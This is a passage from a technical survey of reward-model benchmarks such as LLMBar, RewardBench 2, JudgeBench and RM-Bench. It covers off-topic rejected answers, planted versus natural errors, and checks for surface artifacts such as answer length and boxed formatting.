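Lambert and colleagues give a slightly different explanation. They say the two answers share a style, for example because the same version of GPT-4 wrote both, and differ only subtly in subject. This doesn't match how LLMBar's makers generated most of these pairs, and it wouldn't explain the lowest scores. If the styles matched, a reward model that couldn't tell the two questions apart would score about 50%, not 17.4%.

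A high score on Neighbor can also mislead. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat has the best Neighbor score in the table, 83.6%, but it got only 57.3% on RewardBench's ordinary Chat section, where the chosen answer usually comes from the stronger model. It seems to mark polished answers down, as SOLAR seemed to on RM-Bench. ArmoRM's 67.9% on Neighbor is better evidence of attention to the question, because ArmoRM also got 96.9% on Chat. LLMBar has no second version of each pair with the styles reversed, so we can't tell from its scores alone whether a model is attending to the question or penalizing polish.

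An experiment with GPT-4 as the judge suggests that some failures occur because the judge values other qualities above following the instruction, even when it can detect the mismatch. With a plain request to pick the better answer, GPT-4 got 64.2% on Neighbor and 76.6% on GPTInst. When Zeng and colleagues added a few rules, chiefly that carrying out the instruction comes before helpfulness or detail, accuracy rose to 78.7% and 86.4%. A reward model that only returns a number normally gets no such rules, so it has to learn its priorities from its training pairs.

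### The Focus set in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 uses this method for Focus, its largest domain, which has 495 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. Malik and colleagues took prompts from real users, had a language model rewrite them slightly, and used answers to the rewritten prompts as rejected answers. Each item has one on-topic answer and three off-topic ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

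One user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen answer sets out the arguments on each side. The rejected answers cover the bombings' effects on international relations, their long-term environmental impact, and the shift in American public opinion. All four open with a general sentence and then announce a list or an overview, so style does little to distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected ones. The difference in subject is also wider than in the fish example, because the rejected answers list consequences instead of reasons.

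Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but did not check every item. Some rewritten prompts could therefore be as close in meaning to the original as "remorse" is to "guilt", which would make the label arbitrary. The scores suggest that this is rare. The best model scored 98.4%, so it failed about 8 of the 495 items. A reward model would fail about half of the items in which one rejected answer was as good as the chosen one, and about three quarters of those in which all three were. Unless some other cue reveals the chosen answer, Focus is unlikely to contain more than about twenty arbitrary labels.

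Oddly, several dedicated reward models with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored above 96% on Focus, while Claude Opus 4 got 86.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, got 80.5%. Gemini had the best mathematics score among the leading models, at 89.8%. The general-purpose models used a different format, either rating each answer or picking one of four, which may account for some of the gap. The small models may also have been trained on similar items.

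### Training data made by the same recipe

Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu mix has about 270,000 pairs, and GPT-4o judged which answer in each was better. The Skywork mix has about 80,000 pairs from several public datasets. The table gives Focus accuracy for the best model from each combination of starting model and data.

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
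|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 71.3 | 93.7 | 88.9 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 72.3 | 89.3 | 85.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 72.5 | 86.3 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Tulu 70B SFT | 63.2 | not reported | 77.8 |

Models trained on Skywork data scored 7 to 22 points higher on Focus than models trained on Tulu data, although the Skywork mix is less than a third of the size. Their accuracy on factual errors was 8 to 13 points lower, so they were not better judges in general. A larger model did not make up for the missing data either, since Tulu 70B SFT, trained on the Tulu mix, did worse on Focus than the 8B version. This suggests that something specific in the Skywork pairs improves Focus accuracy.

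The Skywork mix contains off-topic pairs. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 81,973 pairs, of which 8,504 come from the OffsetBias dataset. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built that dataset in *OffsetBias* to counteract judges' tendency to prefer attractive wrong answers. They made 3,062 of its pairs with a method they describe as an adaptation of GPTInst. GPT-4 alters a prompt under the same three conditions, which are worded almost identically. The chosen answer comes from GPT-3.5 or the source dataset, and the rejected one is GPT-4's answer to the altered prompt. GPT-4 also checks whether the two prompts ask the same thing. About 3.7% of the Skywork mix therefore teaches the distinction that Focus tests.

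Park and colleagues measured the effect of these pairs by leaving them out of training. They trained one judge, based on Llama 3 8B, on ordinary preference data plus OffsetBias, and trained others without one part or the other.

| Training data | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| With all of OffsetBias | 81.4 | 88.7 | 80.5 |
| Without the off-topic pairs | 67.2 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
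| Without the pairs with deliberate errors | 77.6 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

Leaving out the off-topic pairs lowered the score on LLMBar by 14 points but barely changed the scores on the other two tests, which use more ordinary comparisons of answers. The benefit extended beyond GPT-4's own alterations. Adding the whole dataset raised accuracy from 73.4 to 91.8% on GPTInst and from 64.2 to 81.0% on Neighbor, where the similar prompt comes from a search. On GPTOut, where the rejected answer responds unhelpfully to the right prompt, accuracy rose by only one point.

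A model could learn from these pairs to compare the answer with the question, or it could learn to give low scores to prose that sounds like GPT-4, which wrote most of the rejected answers in OffsetBias. Park and colleagues raise the second possibility, but the model probably learns more than that. When they added OffsetBias to the reward model FsfairX, accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 65.1 to 80.7%, while accuracy on Chat fell from 99.4 to 97.2%. A model that had learned to reject polished answers would have lost far more on Chat. High Focus scores also suggest that models judge more than style, if the answers in most items match in style as closely as those about the atomic bomb.

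It is harder to tell how much of the 22-point gain on Tulu 8B SFT comes from the off-topic pairs, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues report no training run on the final mix with OffsetBias removed. For Chat Hard, the choice of sources mattered more than the later filtering. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3% when trained on an older collection of 700,000 pairs that did not include OffsetBias, 84.5% when trained on the unfiltered Skywork sources, and 87.3% when trained on the final mix. But OffsetBias is not the only difference between the sources. ArmoRM labelled nearly three quarters of the pairs in the final mix, and it was already comparatively good at LLMBar's adversarial sets, so training on its labels may have passed on some of that ability. Given the results on LLMBar, the off-topic pairs are probably the largest single cause of the gain, but confirming this would require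 training on the same mix without those 3,062 pairs.

The model that scored 98.4%, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, belongs to a later generation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a new collection of 26 million curated pairs, so the makeup of the older mix does not directly explain that score. However, the first-generation Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the 80,000 pairs, had already scored 96.2% on Focus, which left little room for improvement.

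Ordinary contamination checks would not flag any of this. After RewardBench's maintainers warned them of an overlap, Liu, Zeng and colleagues searched their data for prompts that shared runs of seven or more words with the benchmark, and removed about 5,000. After retraining on the cleaned data, one model's Chat Hard accuracy rose 1.1 points and the other's fell 1.5. Such a search does not catch training pairs built the same way as the test's pairs but from different prompts. Using those pairs is not improper, but it changes what a high score means. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B rejects a polished answer to the wrong question almost every time, yet it scored 33.9% on RM-Bench's Hard chat comparisons, where the polished answer addresses the right question but gets a fact wrong.

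## Are planted errors as hard to spot as the errors models make by themselves?

An on-topic rejected answer usually has to contain an error. Benchmark makers can plant errors by adding them to answers on purpose, or they can collect natural errors, which models make while trying to answer correctly. RM-Bench uses both kinds. GPT-4o deliberately inserted the factual errors in the chat items, but it made the mistakes in the mathematics and code items by accident. If planted errors are easier to spot, a benchmark that relies on them will overstate how well reward models catch errors in real use.

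### The cost of each method

Errors can be planted in an answer to any prompt, and whoever plants them knows what is wrong with the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested how well people check a model's reasoning, so the researchers needed to know exactly which step was faulty. They found natural errors too hard to control, so they made 42 flawed solutions by putting a miscalculation or a false premise into correct ones, and checked each by hand.

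Planting errors can also produce many flawed examples. *FormalRx* (2026) covers the translation of mathematics into a language that a computer can check. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to write about 70,000 flawed versions of about 17,000 correct translations. Some did not compile and others failed a second model's check of the error label, which left 52,521, or about three for every correct translation.

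Natural errors are scarcer than planted ones, because a model has to make a mistake and someone then has to confirm it. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) put 1,400 college-level exam questions to GPT-4o several times each. Only 347 questions drew both a right and a wrong answer, and the number was 233 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were multiple-choice questions with an answer key, whereas for an open question someone has to check every claim in the answer.

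The distinction matters because the errors a reward model has to detect in practice are mostly natural ones. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the generator isn't instructed to make mistakes, so the ones it makes are in text it rated as plausible. A model instructed to make a mistake may produce quite different errors.

### The factuality experiment in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues compared the two kinds of error while building the factuality items of RewardBench 2. They collected answers to real users' questions from nine language models. Some answers were ordinary attempts, and others came from models with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the question) to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted all the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Each item then combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of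 the four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

The researchers tried three versions of the factuality set, with rejected answers that were all natural, all planted, or a mixture. The all-natural version was the hardest for reward models, which suggests that planted errors are easier for them to spot. But using only natural errors would have left fewer items, so the researchers used 213 natural and 269 planted. That makes 482, while the benchmark's summary table lists 475 factuality items, a difference too small to matter.

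A separate comparison tested whether it matters if one model or several write the answers. Within each version, the four answers in an item either all came from the same model or were drawn at random from the whole pool. Neither method was clearly harder, and scores under the different methods correlated above 0.85. That figure seems to apply only to the choice between one generator and several. It doesn't establish that natural and planted errors would rank reward models in the same order, which a benchmark maker would most want to know before mixing the two kinds of error.

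This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that natural errors are harder to spot. But Malik and colleagues report no accuracies for the three versions, so the gap could be 2 points or 20. Two other factors could also explain it.

- The questions may differ. Any question can have a planted error, but natural errors collect on questions that models find difficult, and an unfamiliar subject could make the errors hard to spot whatever their origin. Separating the two effects would require planted and natural errors on the same questions.
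- The labels may be less reliable. When a model has been told to make an error, there is good reason to think that its answer contains one. For a natural error, the only evidence is that GPT-4o and Claude say so. If they sometimes condemn a correct answer, the natural version will contain more arbitrary labels and look harder as a result.

But the filter also excludes errors that neither GPT-4o nor Claude can detect, so the natural errors in the set are probably easier to spot than the errors models make in general.

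One published example is a question about the difference between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One rejected answer includes a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test matches, which sounds very much like an error a model was told to make. Another limits each innings to 90 minutes, and a third has each team playing at least four innings, when the maximum is two. Malik and colleagues don't say which of these errors were requested, and the last two could easily be mistakes a model made by itself.

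Claude 3.7 Sonnet had agreed with the label of every item that survived the filter, yet it scored only 73.3% on this set when the researchers tested it as an ordinary judge. The difference in wording is a likely reason. In the filter, the model had to pick the most accurate answer, while in the test it had to pick the best answer or rate each one out of ten. Similarly, GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar rose when it was prompted to prioritize the instruction. A model may detect some of these errors when it is looking for errors, but give them too little weight when it is judging overall quality.

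### Right and wrong attempts by one model

Tan and colleagues used only natural errors, and they didn't need a judge because they started from questions with known answers. Their knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options each. The reasoning and mathematics problems come from LiveBench, and the programming problems come from LiveCodeBench. As with RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs, the researchers marked GPT-4o's attempts automatically and paired a correct one with an incorrect one.

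JudgeBench starts from harder questions than RM-Bench. It expects that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

They considered drawing the answers from several models but decided against it because a weak model's mistakes may be too obvious, a difference in style may reveal which answer is correct, and a judge may favour its own writing. Malik and colleagues found a slight version of this last bias in reward models, which ranked answers from the language model they were built on higher than other reward models did. If both answers in a pair come from the same generator, this bias can't favour one over the other.

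The automatic check sometimes failed a correct solution because of its format, and pairing that solution with another correct one would have produced a meaningless item. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge each solution regardless of format, and they dropped answers on which the two checks disagreed. The final benchmark has 350 pairs.

The correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, so a reward model can't gain much by preferring long answers or short ones. But natural errors from a single generator don't guarantee equal lengths in each pair. In RM-Bench's chat items, where GPT-4o planted the errors, the wrong answers are longer than the correct ones.

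The table shows some of the published results. The first four rows are reward models, and the rest are language models acting as judges. Each judge wrote its own answer to the question before comparing the two candidates.

| Model | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Code (42) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
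| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |

The reward models were among the leaders on RewardBench at the time, but they did only moderately better than chance on JudgeBench. On code they did no better than guessing, though 42 pairs are too few to conclude much more. Tan and colleagues report a top accuracy of 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs. Those code pairs contain planted bugs, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting, because JudgeBench's problems are also harder. Tan and colleagues suspect that the RewardBench scores are high because reward models have trained on data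 that overlaps with the benchmark.

(JudgeBench has become easier since. The best score in a comparison by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, is 73.4%, and Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, still use it as one of their five tests.)

Judges and reward models are scored on different scales. A judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. A judge guessing at random would therefore pass 25% of the pairs, while a reward model scoring answers at random would pass 50%. Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simpler prompt as no better than random guessing. For the same reason, their comparison between Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model (62.3%) and a judge based on the same Llama model (40.9%) exaggerates the benefit of reward-model training.

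The researchers also had the judges solve the problems themselves, and most models scored about the same on both tasks. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. This fits the idea that spotting a natural error in a hard problem takes about as much skill as solving it. However, GPT-4o judged better than it solved in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%) and worse in code (59.5% against 73.8%). The strict scoring of judges may account for part of the gap in code, but it makes the result in mathematics more striking.

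### Errors are hardest for the model that made them

Using one generator may make the test unfair to that generator. To measure this, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o had the best score on Claude's pairs, 53.9%, but did slightly better on its own, at 56.6%. Claude's pairs therefore seem harder for all the judges, and hardest for Claude.

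This is partly a selection effect. Claude's set consists of questions that Claude answers inconsistently, which puts Claude at a disadvantage. Other models share that disadvantage only if the same questions are hard for them. A reward model built on the generator would share it too, which could be a problem in practice because developers often train a reward model from the same base model as the policy it will score. Testing such a reward model on natural errors from an unrelated model might then make it look better than it is.

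A planted error doesn't come from a gap in the generator's knowledge. A model that inserts a false date into its own correct answer presumably knew the right date, so a reward model with similar knowledge should have a fair chance of noticing the error. This may be the main reason planted errors are easier to spot, although the factuality experiment doesn't test it.

### When there is no answer key

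Questions from real users rarely come with a verified solution. For the 183 mathematics items in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues sampled five answers from each of eight models and treated the majority answer as correct. Because the same solution can come in different units or with different rounding, they used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to decide which sampled answers matched it. Each item combines one matching answer with three that don't match. They found that neither the vote nor the matching was reliable enough, so they checked every item by hand.

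A majority vote works well if the models make independent mistakes. If each model is right 60% of the time and the errors scatter over many wrong answers, the right answer will nearly always win. But models often make the same mistake, and three of the eight models were versions of Qwen 2.5, so they would supply 15 of the 40 votes if each answer counts equally. When a common mistake wins the vote, the label is reversed, and reward models that prefer the right answer are marked wrong. This would be a serious weakness without the check by hand.

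Natural errors can also be obvious. One item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. All three rejected answers call it obtuse, and one of them states that 80° is greater than 90°. Someone planting subtle errors would probably have discarded that answer.

### Natural failures to follow an instruction

RewardBench 2 has a third set that relies on natural errors, with 160 items on precise instructions. Each prompt is a real question with an added constraint, and the three rejected answers are attempts that failed to obey it. For example, a user asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and the rejected answers leave some sentences without one.

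In this set, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. An answer can be good because it follows the constraint or because it answers the question well, and Malik and colleagues say it is unclear which should count for more. If a weak model wrote the answer that follows the constraint and a strong model wrote the others, a reader could reasonably prefer one of the others. When one model writes all four, they should be about equally good apart from the constraint.

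That doesn't solve the problem entirely, because obeying a constraint can make an answer worse. The researchers therefore removed the most extreme constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and read the items by hand.

These were the hardest items in the benchmark. The best reward model scored 66.3% and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. Anyone who looked for a missing emoji would find it. Reward models may do badly on these items because such constraints are rare in their training data, or because a small violation barely changes how good the answer seems. How hard an error is to spot evidently depends on both how well it is hidden and what the reward model has learned to look for.

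### What a correct final answer can hide

Checking only the final answer can't catch answers that are right for the wrong reasons. JudgeBench's knowledge questions are especially prone to this problem because they are multiple-choice. If GPT-4o picked one of ten options at random on each attempt, ten attempts would include at least one right and one wrong answer 65% of the time, by the formula for mixed outcomes given earlier. The question would then be eligible for a pair, although the reasoning in the "correct" answer would be no better than in the other. Questions the model reliably answers correctly produce no pair, so the selection favours questions on which the model guesses.

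Most of the pairs are probably not like this. When Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o solve the knowledge questions in the final set, it got 48.7% right, far more than the 10% expected from guessing. But some pairs of lucky and unlucky guesses have surely got in. A reward model that knows the answer can still judge these pairs correctly, but one that judges the quality of the reasoning has no basis for choosing. A careful solution can also go wrong in the last line and lose to a muddled one that reaches the right answer.

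A lucky guess is less likely in mathematics and code, because the model doesn't pick its answer from a list. The best available protection there seems to be an automatic check combined with a person reading the solutions, as in RewardBench 2's mathematics items. This is expensive, which helps explain why that set has only 183 items.

Planted errors avoid most of this trouble. If an editor takes a solution that someone has checked and found sound, then breaks one step, the original has both the better reasoning and the better answer.

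### When planted errors are harder

The RewardBench 2 result concerns errors that a language model plants when prompted to. People who take more care can plant errors that are harder to spot. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They asked the contractors to confirm that a language model that reviews code missed each bug in at least one of three tries. The natural errors came from answers that a contractor had already marked down for a clear fault. People had more trouble catching the inserted bugs than the natural ones.

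However, both sets of bugs were selected. The inserted bugs had to get past a reviewer, while the natural set included only bugs that a person had already caught. McAleese and colleagues point out that this makes the natural bugs easier to spot almost by definition. Answer keys and unit tests don't have this limitation because they can expose errors that no reader noticed. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict RewardBench 2's finding, but it does rule out the general claim that planted errors are easy to spot.

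The researchers also worried that tampering might leave traces. They trained models to tell edited code from unedited code, and found that small models struggled while larger ones did steadily better. A strong reward model might therefore detect that something had been inserted without identifying the bug. Developers of reward model benchmarks with planted errors could run the same check with little effort.

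The kind of error planted also affects how hard it is to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) damaged chains of reasoning by omitting a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a fact. Omissions were the hardest to spot for people and for every model tested, probably because there is no false sentence to notice. A model told to make factual errors will mostly write false sentences, so benchmarks built this way may be testing the easier errors.

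Benchmark builders could try to make planted errors more realistic by imitating the errors models make. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared errors that a program inserted into multiplication problems with three models' own mistakes. With 10,000 tries per problem, the program exactly reproduced between 95 and 99% of those mistakes, but training on its errors did not teach the models to correct themselves. The experiment is about training rather than testing, and arithmetic allows far fewer kinds of mistake than an essay does. Still, it suggests that planted errors can look like a model's own without having the same effect.

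A benchmark can also use both kinds of error and keep them apart. *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025), a test of how well models debug data-science code, has GPT-4o insert some errors and takes others from a weaker model's attempts to solve the problems (Llama 3.1 8B). If RewardBench 2 reported its natural and planted factuality items separately, readers could see which reward models do well only on the planted ones.

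Even natural errors differ depending on who made them. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 high-school students' exam answers and had language models answer the same 14 problems as a student would. Experts marked all the answers, and four judges then tried to reproduce the marks. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the models' answers. GPT-5.2 was off by that much on 41.1% of the students' answers and 26.9% of the models'. When a second person re-marked 50 of the students' answers, none of the marks differed by two points.

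The models' answers contained slightly more faulty passages than the students' work, so the gap was not simply due to cleaner answers. But the models' errors were more alike, and rewriting the answers in a different style did not close the gap. This may not matter much for a reward model that will only score language models, but a benchmark whose errors all come from language models, whether planted or natural, is likely to be too easy a test for one that will grade homework.

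## Can a pair be solved without reading the prompt?

An answer that describes 80° as greater than 90° is wrong whatever the question was, so a reward model can legitimately score it below the chosen answer without reading the prompt. But a model might also get a pair right because the benchmark's chosen answers are usually longer or have a particular layout. A surface feature like this is an artifact because it correlates with the label but isn't the reason for it.

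Benchmark makers can look for artifacts with a response-only baseline, a predictor given the answers but not the prompt. If it picks the chosen answer much more often than chance, the answers contain clues to the label. Finding out whether those clues are artifacts or visible mistakes takes more work.

### A test from natural language inference

The method comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. In one example, the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The contradictory hypothesis is that she is not taking money for her sticks, and the neutral one is that she sells them to help provide for her family.

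*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that such habits were common. For example, workers often wrote a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose to the premise. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the label using only the words and two-word phrases in the hypothesis. It did well enough for them to conclude that a system could perform well on these datasets without doing any inference.

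*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) argues that the label should depend on both sentences, so the hypothesis alone should not predict it. This is convincing for inference data, because almost any hypothesis follows from some premises and contradicts others, but less convincing for reward model benchmarks, because a false answer is usually false under every prompt.

Artifacts also appear when language models write the data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers on hypotheses from three language models, and the classifiers clearly beat always guessing the most common label. They also did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on those written by people, which suggests that language models share writing patterns. Most answers in reward model benchmarks come from language models, so similar artifacts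 could easily appear there.

### How to run the checks

| Check | Procedure | Result on a clean set of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Longest-answer rule | Pick the longer answer every time | About 50% |
| Surface-feature classifier | Train on features such as length and headings, then test on pairs with new prompts | About 50% |
| Reward model without the prompt | Score both answers with a blank prompt or one from another item | About 50% if only the prompt decides the label, otherwise possibly higher |
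| Rescoring after paraphrase | Reword both answers and score them again | The same accuracy, with few changed verdicts |

The longest-answer rule needs no training and takes seconds to run. A score far below 50% is as bad as one far above it, because choosing the shortest answer would then score well. With n pairs, the standard error around chance is 50/√n percentage points, which is 2.7 points for 350 pairs and 5.2 for 92.

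Chosen and rejected answers can have the same average length even when picking the longer one usually works. Suppose the chosen answer is 10 tokens longer in nine pairs and 90 tokens shorter in the tenth. The averages are equal, but picking the longer answer gets 90% of the pairs right. The near-equal averages in JudgeBench therefore suggest but don't prove that length doesn't give away the chosen answer.

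Length is worth checking first because reward models learn to favour longer answers. According to figures that Wang and colleagues cite in *Patterning in Practice*, the longer answer is chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and reward models trained on these datasets amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. A benchmark with the same imbalance would give these models credit for favouring longer answers.

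The classifier covers several features at once. For answers A and B with lists of measured features f(A) and f(B), a suitable model is

P(A is the chosen answer) = σ(w · (f(A) − f(B)))

where w holds one learned weight per feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score r(y) = w · f(y), so the classifier is in effect a tiny reward model that knows nothing but surface features. All pairs that share a prompt have to go on the same side of the split between training and test data. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons out of six answers, for example. With a random split, the classifier would meet the same answers in training and in testing, and could score points by recognising them.

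*Patterning in Practice* lists features that would suit this purpose. They are counts of characters, words, paragraphs, list items, headings and words in capitals, and flags for stock refusal phrases. The researchers measured them on reward model training data, but the same code would run on a benchmark.

Removing the prompt from a reward model's input tests for cues that nobody thought to list. Some reward models may behave erratically when the prompt is blank, because that is an unusual input. A prompt from another item looks normal but makes both answers irrelevant, so results should be averaged over several random assignments. The difference between accuracy with and without the real prompt roughly measures how much the model gains from it. A stricter test, closer to the 2018 method, is to train a new model on the answers alone.

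Paraphrasing tests whether a reward model's verdict depends on wording. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use a related method during training. They edit the surface of the chosen answer, for instance by removing formatting or padding, and compare the lead

m = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

with the lead m′ after the edit. They record the size of the change, |m − m′|, and whether the preference has flipped (m′ < 0). They argue that a longer chosen answer does no harm if the preference survives the edit. This seems right, and it is something a length rule can't detect.

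A benchmark audit is fairer if it edits both answers, since stripping the formatting from only one creates a new difference in style. It also helps to count flipped verdicts in both directions. If a paraphrase turns 10% of the verdicts from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though the rewording changed a fifth of the verdicts.

The result also depends on the reward model, so a pair that misleads one may not mislead another, or even the same one later in training. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model while giving sensitive pairs less weight. It scored 73.1% on RM-Bench when they recomputed each pair's sensitivity throughout training, but 66.4% when they computed it only once, before training. Ordinary training gave 69.0%.

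### The boxed answers in RewardBench

The best-known artifact in a reward model benchmark is in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the chosen answer always puts its result in a LaTeX box (\boxed{}) and the rejected answer always puts it under "# Answer". One problem is to find an angle of a triangle inscribed in a circle, given that one side is the diameter and another angle is 14°. The chosen answer ends with 76° in a box, while the rejected answer ends with 90 under "# Answer".

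A one-line program that looks for the box would get 100% on these pairs. If it guessed at random on every code pair, it would score about 75% on the whole Reasoning section.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models rely on this cue by swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics, so that the correct answer came under the heading and the wrong one in the box. The test covered seven conventional reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024 and three language models trained as judges (the last three rows).

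| Model | Original format | Formats swapped |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98 | 91 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95 | 73 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 94 | 95 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 93 | 80 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 91 | 86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91 | 71 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 55 | 53 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 97 | 83 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 95 | 80 |
| Self-taught-evaluator-Llama3.1-70B | 84 | 79 |

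The inequalities for RM-Bench's Easy and Hard comparisons also apply here, with b as the extra score for a box. A reward model passes an original pair when d > −b and a swapped one when d > b. The drop in accuracy from original to swapped pairs is therefore roughly the share of pairs in which format outweighs content. That share is more than a fifth for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and close to zero for InternLM2. If the formats matched, Skywork's accuracy would presumably be between 73 and 95%.

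None of the models relied on the box alone, because the accuracy of a model that did would have fallen from 100% to zero when the formats were swapped. But the accuracies after the swap don't measure mathematical judgment alone, because a person wrote the chosen answers and a language model wrote the rejected ones, and other signs of authorship remain.

The swap is one of 28 changes in *reWordBench*. Another adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct Python programs and "# good" to every line of the faulty ones. Accuracy fell from 96 to 10% for GRM-Llama3.2-3B and from 93 to 22% for the Skywork 8B model. When the researchers put "# bad" on both programs as a control, the two models scored 90 and 93%, so the comments did little harm unless they differed between the answers.

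Artifacts can also distort the ranking of reward models. The conventional reward model with the best original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues trained one reward model in the standard way and another to score paraphrases of an answer similarly. The standard model scored higher on the original Reasoning pairs (86.6% against 84.9%) but lower on the altered ones (65.9% against 69.1%). Developers still report RewardBench scores, though some add a warning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, for instance, calls RewardBench the most widely used reward model benchmark and notes its "known biases".

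### Prompts in code

None of the 28 changes removes the prompt. The closest is a cipher that shifts each letter of the prompt along the alphabet, by 13 places in one version and 2 in the other. The reward model gets a short explanation of the cipher and the encoded question, followed by the usual answers in plain English. Language models are trained on a lot of text with a shift of 13, so the shift of 2 tests whether they can handle a less common one.

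With a shift of 2, nine of the ten models scored between 59 and 80% on RewardBench, compared with 71 to 95% with the prompts in plain English. The tenth, GRM-Llama3-8B, fell from 92 to 19%. Reversing its choice on every pair would have given 81%, so GRM could evidently still tell most chosen answers from rejected ones, but it gave higher scores to the rejected ones for reasons the accuracies don't show.

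These results suggest that reward models can solve much of RewardBench without understanding the question, but they don't prove it, because some of the models can probably read the cipher. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B scored 86% with the familiar shift and 80% with the unfamiliar one, and the Self-taught evaluator scored 78% and 67%. If the prompts had been equally unreadable in both versions, the scores should have been about the same. A blank prompt would have avoided this problem.

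### Length and refusals on RM-Bench

On RM-Bench, a rule that always picks the longer answer should score about 50% overall, much like a scorer that always favours the more elaborate answer. The more elaborate styles are normally longer, so the rule gets the three Easy comparisons in the style matrix right, gets the three Hard ones wrong, and does about as well as guessing when the styles match.

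The pattern is less strict in code, where detailed chosen answers average 628 tokens and Markdown rejected answers average 658. The gap is small enough that the chosen answer must be longer in some Hard comparisons, and the rule will score above zero.

RM-Bench as a whole comes close to passing the length check, even though length almost completely determines the label in two of its three splits. This is by design, but it means that anyone auditing a benchmark should run the check on each subset separately.

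In its length-only retraining, *Patterning in Practice* replaced the model's preference for long answers with a preference for short ones, and the model's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 74.0% to 64.6%. If length were unrelated to the label in RewardBench 2, this change should have had little effect on the score, so the drop could mean that the best answers there tend to be longer. But the retraining may also have damaged the model in other ways, and there was only one run. Always picking the longest answer in RewardBench 2 and measuring the accuracy would be a quick way to check whether the best answers tend to be longer.

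RM-Bench's safety items have a different imbalance, because the chosen answer is more often a refusal than a helpful reply. A rule that always prefers the refusal, without reading the prompt, gets 284 of 441 items right, or 64%. It would get 50% if refusals and helpful replies were chosen equally often.

### The audit of Personalized RewardBench

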